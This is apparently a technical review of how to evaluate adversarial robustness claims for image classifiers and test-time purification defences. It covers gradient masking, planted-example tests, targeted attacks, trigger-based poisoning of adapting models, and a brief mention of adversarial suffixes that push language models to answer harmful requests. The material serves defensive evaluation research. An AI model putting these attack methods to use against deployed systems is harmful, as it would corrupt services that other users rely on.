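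*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example of gradient masking in classifiers that read marks on voting ballots. Two of the networks were often so confident that their gradients became exactly zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. On a third network, APGD's results did not consistently rise or fall as the budget grew. Nobody had designed these networks to resist attacks, so masking can arise by accident.

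Evaluators should compare white-box and query-based attacks image by image as well as on average. Carlini and colleagues expect a gradient-free attack to succeed on very few images where a gradient attack fails. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) runs this check with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model but one, and the paper concludes that only that model masks its gradients. That conclusion is a bit generous to the other models, because SPSA used only 16 samples per estimate for most of them and may have been a weak attack.

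The check is even less informative for many test-time defences because they are randomised, and Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks do badly against randomised models. If a query-based attack beats the white-box attack on a randomised purifier, the result is strong evidence of gradient masking, but the evaluator learns little if it does worse.

A flat curve of accuracy against attack steps is also ambiguous. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 52.23% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD and 52.10% after 1,000, and takes this as a sign that gradients were not masked. But an attack with no usable gradient would also produce a flat curve, at close to clean accuracy. Plotting from zero steps shows whether the attack lowered accuracy before the curve levelled off. Even if it did, the attack may have settled on a poor solution, so restarts and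 a different loss are worth trying.

An attack can fail because of a flaw in its code even when the gradients are fine. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the PGD implementations in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last image of the run, even if an earlier one had fooled the model and the last one did not. The evaluator can detect this by counting the inputs for which it happens, and fix it by saving any image that fools the model during the run and returning that instead.

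Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences fail some items. One clear warning sign is still good evidence that the attack failed, but finding none is only weak evidence that it worked. They also recommend testing the attack where it should succeed, for instance with the defence's randomness fixed, with the defence weakened, or on a deliberately broken model.

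### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned the deliberately broken model into a standard test. They modify the defended classifier so that at least one adversarial example certainly exists for each image, then check whether the evaluator's attack finds one. For a clean image x and a budget ε, the test works as follows:

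1. Draw random "inner" points at a distance of less than ξε from x, where ξ is below 1, and random "boundary" points at a distance of exactly ε.
2. Pass all of them through the defended network f\*, leaving out its last layer, and record the features that come out.
3. Train a new last layer g to give the label 0 to the inner points and x itself, and the label 1 to the boundary points. If g cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
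4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier h(x) = g(f\*(x)). Every boundary point is an adversarial example for h, so a sound attack should succeed.
5. Give a random search about as many queries as the attack used, to see how easy the test is.

The test keeps nearly all of the defence in place, including anything that obstructs its gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues counted an attack as passing the test if it succeeded on at least 95% of images.

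They applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed it. This proportion can't be used to estimate how often evaluations fail in general, because other researchers had already broken most of the 13. The two defences that nobody had broken yet are more persuasive cases.

For one of these, the original attack found a planted example on only 4% of images. The code had let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze them and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The revised attack succeeded on every test image and, on the real defence, cut robust accuracy from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

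The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, so the test needs two versions. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted examples, and in the inverted version it rejects them. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 26% on the regular version and 63% on the inverted one. An attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector together scored 99% and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. The same pair of tests could be adapted to the detection gates in CLIP defences.

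A third defence, which constrains the network's hidden features, shows how far apart three standard attacks can be:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, as in the original evaluation | 32.32% |
| APGD | 8.16% |
| FAB | 0.71% |

When Zimmermann and colleagues made the planted examples harder to find, PGD and APGD found fewer of them, while FAB still found one for every image. An evaluator who had run only PGD could therefore have learned from this test that the 32% figure was unreliable.

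Evaluators have to tune the test's difficulty. If the test is too easy, random search also passes, and if it is too hard, even a good attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version, relaxing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and then comparing the result with random search. In one of the two flawed evaluations that the test missed, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so passing was weak evidence that the attack was good. In the other, the attack pushed images away from the label the model had predicted instead of the true label, which sometimes corrected the model's errors. The test cannot reveal this mistake because its classifier makes no errors on clean images.

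An attack that fails the test has room for improvement, but it may still be good enough to break the defence. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had already drastically reduced the measured robustness. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

A deterministic purifier can be treated as part of f\*. A randomised purifier needs more care, because a boundary point labelled 1 under one noise draw may be labelled 0 under the next. The evaluator could fix the noise, or keep only planted examples that work on most fresh draws. A purifier that removes nearly all differences between inner and boundary points would also force the evaluator to skip many images, probably those on which the defence works best, so the evaluator should report how many were skipped.

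### The same attack in different libraries

Evaluators usually download an attack instead of writing it, and the choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. The AttackBench benchmark, which ranks attacks rather than defences, tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that on CIFAR-10, APGD achieved 90.9% of the best possible score with the AdvLib library's code and 26% with the ART library's. They say such gaps often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

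The score is called optimality, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, define it through robustness–perturbation curves. Each attack may use the same number of forward and backward passes, and the benchmark keeps the best adversarial example found along the way. For each image, it then takes the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found, which gives the best-known curve for that model. If Aₐ is the area under attack a's curve and A\* the area under the best-known curve,

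optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − Aₐ) / (ρ · ε₀ − A\*)

Here ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. Both areas are computed over budgets from zero to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%, and one that matches the best-known result on every image scores 100%.

For example, suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 90% and the best-known curve reaches zero at 10 brightness steps, so ρ · ε₀ is 9. If the area under the best-known curve is 3.6 and the area under the attack's curve is 5.4, the attack's optimality is (9 − 5.4)/(9 − 3.6) = 3.6/5.4, or 67%. Averaged over budgets, the attack reduces accuracy by two-thirds of the largest reduction known to be possible. The benchmark then averages this score over models, so an attack cannot rank highly by doing well against just one of them.

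The comparison is with the best known attack, not the true optimum, so all the attacks could score close to 100% on a model that masked its gradients from them equally. A high rank also doesn't show that an implementation can handle a purifier. But the gap between the two versions of APGD is so large that an evaluator should first run any downloaded attack on a public model with a well-established robust accuracy. If the attack can't reproduce the known figure, its result on a new defence is unreliable.

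### Realistic compression: most checks passed

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these checks to defences that compress an image with a neural network and reconstruct it before classification. Some compression models are designed only to keep the reconstruction close to the original image. Others are also designed for realism, so that the reconstruction resembles a natural photograph. For example, if compression removes the texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic model fills in plausible new leaves. Räber and colleagues argue that realism, rather than gradient masking, makes these defences hard to attack.

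Their results for two compression models illustrate masking and its absence. Hyperprior does not aim for realism, while CRDR lets the user adjust how realistic its output is. The figures are accuracies on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, a budget of 4/255 and ten attack steps.

| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 46.0% | 61.7% |
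| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% |
| PGD with gradients through the defence | 78.8% | 16.3% | 35.9% |
| BPDA with the identity | 10.9% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate the defence | 1.0% | 29.0% | 47.6% |

BPDA breaks Hyperprior, and an attack that ignores the defence does far better than the white-box attack, to which Hyperprior appears completely robust. Even 400 white-box steps at 16/255 left 77.8% accuracy. As a control, Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, and accuracy was 76.6%, so the real gradient was no more useful than noise. Evaluators could use this control on any defence with little work.

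CRDR shows none of these signs at 4/255. The gradient through the defence gives the strongest attack in the table, and with 400 steps, the accuracy of the high-realism version falls steadily from 36.9% at 2/255 to 1.3% at 16/255. However, ten steps were far too few:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
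| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The advantage of high realism shrinks from 20 points to under 12 at 4/255, and from 16 points to 5 at 8/255. Most of the paper's other comparisons, including one with diffusion purifiers, use ten steps and probably overstate robustness by a similar amount. Part of the remaining advantage comes from clean accuracy, which is 16 points higher with high realism.

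Räber and colleagues also measured how rough the loss surface is around attacked images. Its standard deviation was 0.05 for the undefended classifier, 0.33 for CRDR with low realism and 0.32 with high realism. This supports their claim that adding realism does not add masking, but it is weaker support for the broader claim that masking plays no part, because both versions are about six times as rough as the classifier alone. They acknowledge that at 16/255 the imitation network sometimes gives a stronger attack than the true gradient, which is also a sign of masking.

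We can therefore conclude that high-realism CRDR is harder to break than low-realism CRDR with the attacks tried so far, and that its robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most about 19%. The evidence does not establish that realism protects in general. HiFiC, another realistic model, kept only 11.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, less than the 16.4% of ELIC, which does not aim for realism. Räber and colleagues also found that putting CRDR in front of 11 leading robust classifiers reduced the accuracy of all of them.

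### An oscillator network: one check failed

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report much higher robustness for a different kind of system. Their method, oscillatory predictive learning, trains a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators that synchronise with one another. The oscillators start from random states at every prediction, so evaluating the method raises the same problems as evaluating a randomised purifier, even though it is not an added test-time defence.

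| Attack | CRDR, high realism (ImageNet, 4/255) | Oscillator network (CIFAR-10, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 86.8% |
| White-box PGD, 10 steps | 35.9% | 79.8% |
| White-box PGD, longest run | 19.2% (400 steps) | 76.1% (100 steps) |
| PGD computed on another network | 59.8% (undefended classifier) | 70.6% (separate ResNet-50) |

The datasets and budgets differ, so we can compare the ranking of the attacks but not the accuracies. For CRDR, the white-box attack is much stronger than the transfer attack, as expected. For the oscillator network, perturbations computed on an unrelated ResNet-50 lower accuracy more than a white-box attack with 100 steps and five restarts. They also lower it more than the randomised version of AutoAttack, which left 76.6%. The transfer attack is also stronger under an L2 budget of 0.5, where accuracy is 78.5% under transfer and 82.1% under white-box PGD.

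Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer result means stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. They are reassured that Square Attack did worse than the gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.8%. Square Attack is expected to do worse, but on a randomised model the transfer result is more informative than this comparison.

Predictive pretraining raised the network's accuracy under the randomised AutoAttack by 11.7 points, from 65.0% to 76.6%, but under the transfer attack by only 3.5 points, from 67.1% to 70.6%. AutoAttack was the stronger of the two attacks, as expected, only when the network had no pretraining. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from pretraining making the network harder to attack by gradients, although a transfer attack is too crude to measure how much.

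These results put the network's robust accuracy at 70.6% at most, so they do not support a claim of 76%. Counting an image as correct only if it survives both PGD and the transfer attack could lower that bound, to about 60% if the two attacks broke entirely different images. The results also do not show that the network is more robust than DiffPure. Habibi and colleagues calculate their claimed 5.3-point lead from the 71.3% in DiffPure's original evaluation, which later attacks reduced to the mid-forties.

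The most direct follow-up would be to start the white-box attack from the transferred images, so that it keeps their successes and can add to them. Habibi and colleagues also tested a variant without random starting states, which scored 76.8%. Randomness therefore does not seem to be the main source of the measured robustness, and an evaluator could run both query-based attacks and the planted-example test on that variant without interference from noise.

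## What a white-box untargeted result covers

Suppose an attack has passed its checks, and the evaluator reports 45% robust accuracy against a white-box, untargeted attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An attacker with full access to the defended system can then get a wrong label, no matter which one, for at least 55% of the test images within that budget. The figure does not bound what the attacker could do in another norm or by means other than changing the image being classified.

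### Any wrong label or a chosen one

Let U be the usual, untargeted robust accuracy, and let T be robust accuracy against an attacker who must produce one chosen wrong label tᵢ for each image:

T = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ tᵢ for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

A permitted change that gives an image the wrong label tᵢ is also an untargeted success, so U can't exceed T. If an attacker can get 20 of 100 images classified as "aeroplane" and another 35 only as other wrong labels, T for "aeroplane" is 80% and U is 45%. With a perfect search, U is the share of images that the attacker can't get classified as any wrong label.

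Real attacks usually succeed at least as often when any wrong label counts as when they must produce a chosen one. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on an undefended ImageNet classifier at 16/255. One of them, BFA, fooled the classifier on every image when any wrong label counted, but produced a chosen label on only 27%. Another, OPS, was a slight exception, with 99.8% untargeted success and 100% targeted success. A perfect search on the same images could not produce this gap of one image in 500, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success.

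Larger reversals happen because an untargeted loss can lead the search towards the wrong competitor. Suppose a classifier gives an image scores of 5 for the true class A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each wrong class by its predicted probability, so B gets about 88% of the weight on the wrong classes, C gets 12%, and the attack moves towards B. If B's score levels off at 4.2 while A's is still 4.5, the attack stalls. Aiming at C from the start might have raised C's score to 4.8 within the same budget and changed the label.

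This is why AutoAttack includes targeted attacks. They count as part of an untargeted evaluation because any label they produce is a valid success.

### A defence that absorbs untargeted attacks

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against which even AutoAttack's targeted parts were not enough. The defence, DUCAT, gives a ten-class classifier 20 outputs, one for each real class and one for its "dummy" partner. The network is trained to label a clean cat "cat" and an attacked cat "dummy cat". At inference, the system reads "dummy cat" as "cat", so an attack that ends in the dummy class fails.

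With K real classes, y the true class and y + K its dummy, an ordinary attack looks for a perturbation such that

z_y < max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

where zᵢ is the network's score for class i. To fool the defended system, the attacker needs

max(z_y, z_(y+K)) < max over i ∉ {y, y+K} of zᵢ

Suppose the scores are 2 for "cat", 6 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog". The first condition holds, but the system still answers "cat". An attack that only lowers the score for "cat" tends to produce scores like these, because training has made the dummy class the easiest one to reach. The loss for "cat" also keeps rising as the dummy's score grows, so further steps keep raising that score.

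DAWA attacks both labels together. It adds the loss for the true class, weighted by α, to the loss for its dummy, weighted by 1 − α, where

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_(y+K))))

Most of the weight goes to whichever label has the higher score, "cat" or "dummy cat". The constant c sets how abruptly the weight shifts when one overtakes the other. A value of about 2 worked best on the main model, while a value of 100, which is almost a hard switch, gave a weaker attack. A hard switch works on one label at a time, so the other label's score can recover.

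Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT in combination with three adversarial training methods. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA with targets, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT + DUCAT | 88.8% | 62.7% | 58.6% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| Consistency-AT + DUCAT | 89.5% | 63.8% | 57.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% |
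| MART + DUCAT | 80.7% | 57.8% | 50.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |

For the first model, the better attack halves the measured robustness, from 58.6% to 29.5%. (A chart in the same paper gives 56.8% and 26.4%, which leads to the same conclusion.) The ranking of the three models also reverses, and MART with DUCAT moves from least robust under AutoAttack to most robust under DAWA. An untargeted DAWA attack on the first model needed only three steps to beat AutoAttack's final result, so AutoAttack fell short because of its objective rather than too few steps.

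AutoAttack's targeted parts probably failed for a similar reason. Their loss compares the true class with the target, so it can raise "dog" above "cat" while "dummy cat" stays above both. DAWA's targeted version pushes towards a wrong class and that class's dummy. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the first model's accuracy from 16.6% to 10.6%, though it used ten times as many steps as the untargeted version.

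DUCAT's protection depends on training, so it is not purely a test-time defence. But the same mismatch can arise whenever a defence changes how the network's outputs determine the final label, for instance by rejecting some images or taking a vote. The attack's loss has to measure distance from a wrong final answer, and scoring has to use the final answer too. An evaluator who scored DUCAT's 20 raw outputs would make the opposite mistake and count harmless moves into the dummy class as failures.

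### How harmful the wrong label is

Robust accuracy under an untargeted attack counts every error equally, however serious it is. If a car's vision system mistakes a stop sign for another sign that requires caution, the consequences may be minor. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, give the example of a system that reads stop signs as "go" signs, which could kill someone.

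When some errors are much worse than others, the evaluator can list the harmful labels for each class and count an attack as successful only if it produces one of them. True robust accuracy under this rule is at least as high as U, but U doesn't determine how much higher. A system with a U of 40% might resist harmful errors on 95% of images or on only 40%, so two defences ranked by U could rank in the opposite order under this rule.

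Targeted tests need strong attacks just as untargeted ones do. *Backdoor as Probe* tested TTC, the CLIP counterattack defence, against targeted attacks on ImageNet at 4/255. TTC kept 25.4% accuracy under PGD but only 6.2% under AutoAttack. An evaluator who ran only targeted PGD might have greatly overestimated TTC's protection against targeted attacks.

### Other norms

True robustness in one norm implies some robustness in another, but usually not much. No single pixel value can change by more than the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, so a CIFAR-10 model that is robust at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 is also robust at an L2 budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, about 16 times as large. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the same amount has an L2 norm √3,072, or about 55, times that amount. Robustness at an L2 budget of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness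 only up to about 2.3/255 in L-infinity.

A defence that resists attacks bounded in one norm can do much worse against attacks bounded in another. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) proposes a purifier that repeatedly adjusts the image towards a combination of versions denoised at different noise levels. In the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, the basic purifier scored 88.3% at the standard L-infinity budget, where DiffPure scored 51.3%, but only 69.2% at the standard L2 budget, where DiffPure scored 82.1%. Adding a term that makes the denoised versions agree raised the L2 score to about 89%. Wesego and Rooshenas might not have found the L2 weakness if they had tested only L-infinity.

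These figures come from 20-step PGD with an approximate gradient, so the true values may be considerably lower. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full purification process on 128 images, the basic version's L-infinity score fell from 88.3% to 71.1%.

### Low-frequency changes

Some changes are hard to notice but don't fit within any of the usual budgets. *DiffBreak*, which criticises how researchers score diffusion purifiers and compute gradients for them, also introduced an attack that makes low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across the image. The attack doesn't limit the change to each pixel, but keeps the picture similar to the original according to LPIPS, a learned measure of how alike two images look. A diffusion purifier removes patterns that look unnatural, but these changes resemble the gradual variation in ordinary photographs, so much of the perturbation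 survives.

Wesego and Rooshenas used this attack on four purifiers on CIFAR-10:

| Purifier | Robust accuracy, low-frequency attack |
|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0.0% |
| DiffPure, with a newer diffusion model | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.4% |
| TARO combined with AAOpt | 90.1% |

The two standard purifiers had zero accuracy, which DiffPure's accuracy in the mid-forties under L-infinity attacks did not predict. The test used only 64 images, but a purifier with a true accuracy above about 5% would rarely score zero on that many.

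The high scores are less certain. Wesego and Rooshenas developed both AAOpt and TARO, and nobody independent of the two defences produced these figures. AAOpt adjusts the image using a learned model of what adversarial perturbations look like, and a purifier that runs its own optimisation is harder to attack than DiffPure. The scores are upper bounds that another group should try to lower.

An evaluator should report the result of an LPIPS-limited attack separately from the robustness–perturbation curve, because it has no ε to plot. The report should state the LPIPS limit and include a few attacked images so that readers can judge whether the changes are acceptable.

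### Transfer between similar purifiers

A white-box result does not measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker has no access to the defence. This matters to a company that might hope to make attacks much harder by keeping its purifier private. Wang and colleagues tested this by computing perturbations on one purifier and submitting them to eight others, without using those purifiers' gradients or querying them beforehand.

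The attack is ordinary 40-step PGD, with each gradient averaged over five noise draws. The attacker's own purifier is a diffusion model shortened to three denoising steps. The eight targets include simple blurring, JPEG compression, DiffPure and several newer diffusion purifiers. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of images on average, counting only images that every system classified correctly beforehand.

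Wang and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses that purifiers share. They added small random noise to images and recorded the pixels where each purifier's output still depended on that noise. These sensitive pixels overlapped between purifiers, and stronger purifiers differed mainly in having fewer of them. This overlap would also weaken a defence that picks a purifier at random for each image, because one perturbation could defeat several purifiers.

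Every purifier was paired with the same undefended ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker had an exact copy of half the target system. Wang and colleagues did this deliberately to isolate the effect of the purifier, and they point out that attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers. A shared classifier therefore doesn't guarantee success. Still, if a company also kept its classifier private, the attack success rate would probably be lower than 80.4%.

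Transfer also depends on the type of defence. PGD succeeded on only 5.8% of images when transferred between adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures at the same budget. AAOpt and the combined version of TARO both kept over 93% accuracy when Wesego and Rooshenas tested them on low-frequency images made against DiffPure. Neither of these optimisation-based purifiers was among Wang and colleagues' targets.

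### Inputs that corrupt a shared model

Robust accuracy is defined for an attacker who changes the image the system is about to classify. This definition is too narrow for a model that keeps learning from incoming data, for example to adapt when a camera starts to produce blurrier pictures, because one user's images can then affect another user's predictions.

Nguyen and Nguyen attacked a simulated service of this kind. The service collects images from several users into a batch, updates the model on the whole batch and then returns the predictions. The attacker knows the original model's weights but not the adaptation method, and cannot see other people's images. The attack works roughly as follows:

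1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small patch, and a wrong label.
2. On a local copy of the model, the attacker simulates many batches and optimises perturbations for the attacker's own images, within an L-infinity budget of 16/255.
3. The optimisation favours perturbations that make images with the trigger receive the chosen label, while other predictions stay close to normal.
4. The attacker submits the perturbed images to the service.
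5. If another user's image in the same batch contains the trigger, perhaps because someone has put a sticker on an object, the updated model tends to give it the chosen label.

On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of images with the trigger, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. Without the attacker's perturbed images, the trigger produced the chosen label about 3% of the time. The attack's success rate was still about 80% when medians replaced batch averages. Averaging the model's weights over time cut the rate to about 13%, but the attacker raised it to 41% by also blurring, cropping and flipping the submitted images.

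Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that attacked images can also worsen a model's predictions on later batches by corrupting the statistics and provisional labels from which it learns.

The adaptation methods in these experiments are meant to handle ordinary changes in the data, not to defend against attacks. But any test-time defence that carries updates over from one image to the next needs the same check. The evaluator can let the attacker control part of each batch and measure accuracy only on the untouched images. A defence that resets for every image and processes each one separately avoids the problem.

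### Attacks on the defence's running time

An attacker may want to slow a system down instead of changing its answers. Defences with a detection gate are particularly at risk because they do extra work on any image that looks suspicious. The defence in *Backdoor as Probe* takes 3.75 milliseconds for a clean image and 57.37 milliseconds for an attacked one, about 15 times as long. If a tenth of images triggered the correction, the average time would rise to about 9.1 milliseconds and the same hardware could process fewer than half as many images.

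An accuracy table does not show the extra time spent when an attacked image triggers the slow correction. If the image still receives the right label, the table counts it as a success for the defence.

The adaptive attack in *Backdoor as Probe* rewards perturbations that fool the classifier without setting off the detector. To test running time, an evaluator could instead maximise the detector's response and record how long the system takes. The results table should then list the average and longest time per image next to accuracy.

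The same test could show whether unnecessary corrections cause mistakes. This seems likely for some defences, since TTC's clean accuracy fell when a looser threshold made it intervene more often.

### What black-box tests add

Many real attackers have less than full access, and a black-box test is the right way to estimate what they can do. Koziak and Guo, for example, prepare attacked images on a separate model and insert them into the stream of test images. Their results apply to an attacker who cannot inspect the deployed system, but don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who optimises for its updates.

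In principle, white-box accuracy should be lower than black-box accuracy. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that white-box accuracy cannot fall below true worst-case robustness and should not exceed robustness against less informed attackers. The upper bound depends on a good white-box search. If a black-box attack lowers accuracy further, the white-box attack is flawed.

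The per-image worst case should therefore include successful black-box attacks. The evaluator can still report black-box accuracy separately, as an estimate of accuracy against attackers without white-box access.

### Certified lower bounds

Every result so far depends on the attacks tried. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated norm and radius can change the system's answer, so it also covers attacks not yet invented. It covers both targeted and untargeted attacks, because a targeted attack also has to change the answer.

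Randomised smoothing, with its vote over noisy copies, is the usual method for randomised defences. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies receive the correct label. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r, the correct label's share of the vote cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, no change smaller than about 0.32 can alter the result of the vote. Because p is an estimate from a finite number of copies, the evaluator also has to state a confidence level.

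The share of images that a system classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius is a lower bound on its robust accuracy at that radius. If that share is 30% and the strongest attack reduces accuracy to 45%, the true value lies between 30% and 45%. Both figures must refer to the same system, because a certificate for a vote over many noisy copies of an image does not apply to a system that purifies each image once.

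The two bounds can be far apart. Chen and colleagues studied randomised defences for language models, where the attacker adds a suffix to a harmful request. They attacked with suffixes of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and still measured more than 60% robustness. They believe the true value is much lower, because a suffix of that length can change the meaning of the request. Their best certificate of this kind covered an average of only 6.41 replaced tokens.

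A certificate also has a narrow scope. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.32 guarantees robustness only up to about 1.5/255 in L-infinity. Low-frequency changes can easily exceed the L2 radius. A proof for a fixed model doesn't apply to one that other users' images can alter, and a certificate doesn't limit how long the system takes to answer.

### A model results statement

A results statement should give readers everything they need to tell which attackers the figure covers. The figures in this example, for a diffusion purifier, are invented:

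Measured robust accuracy is 42% (±4 points) on 512 CIFAR-10 images, and a better attack could lower it. The attacker has full access to the defended system except its random draws, may produce any wrong label, and has an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The evaluators tested three purification strengths, each against PGD attacks of 50, 100 and 200 steps, using gradients through the whole defence and 20 noise draws per gradient. They chose the reported strength on separate images. An image counts as robust only if a majority vote over 50 fresh draws is correct under every attack, including nine targeted attacks and one black-box attack. Clean accuracy under the same voting rule is 90%, compared with 95% without the defence. The evaluation did not cover other norms, low-frequency changes or attacks on running time.
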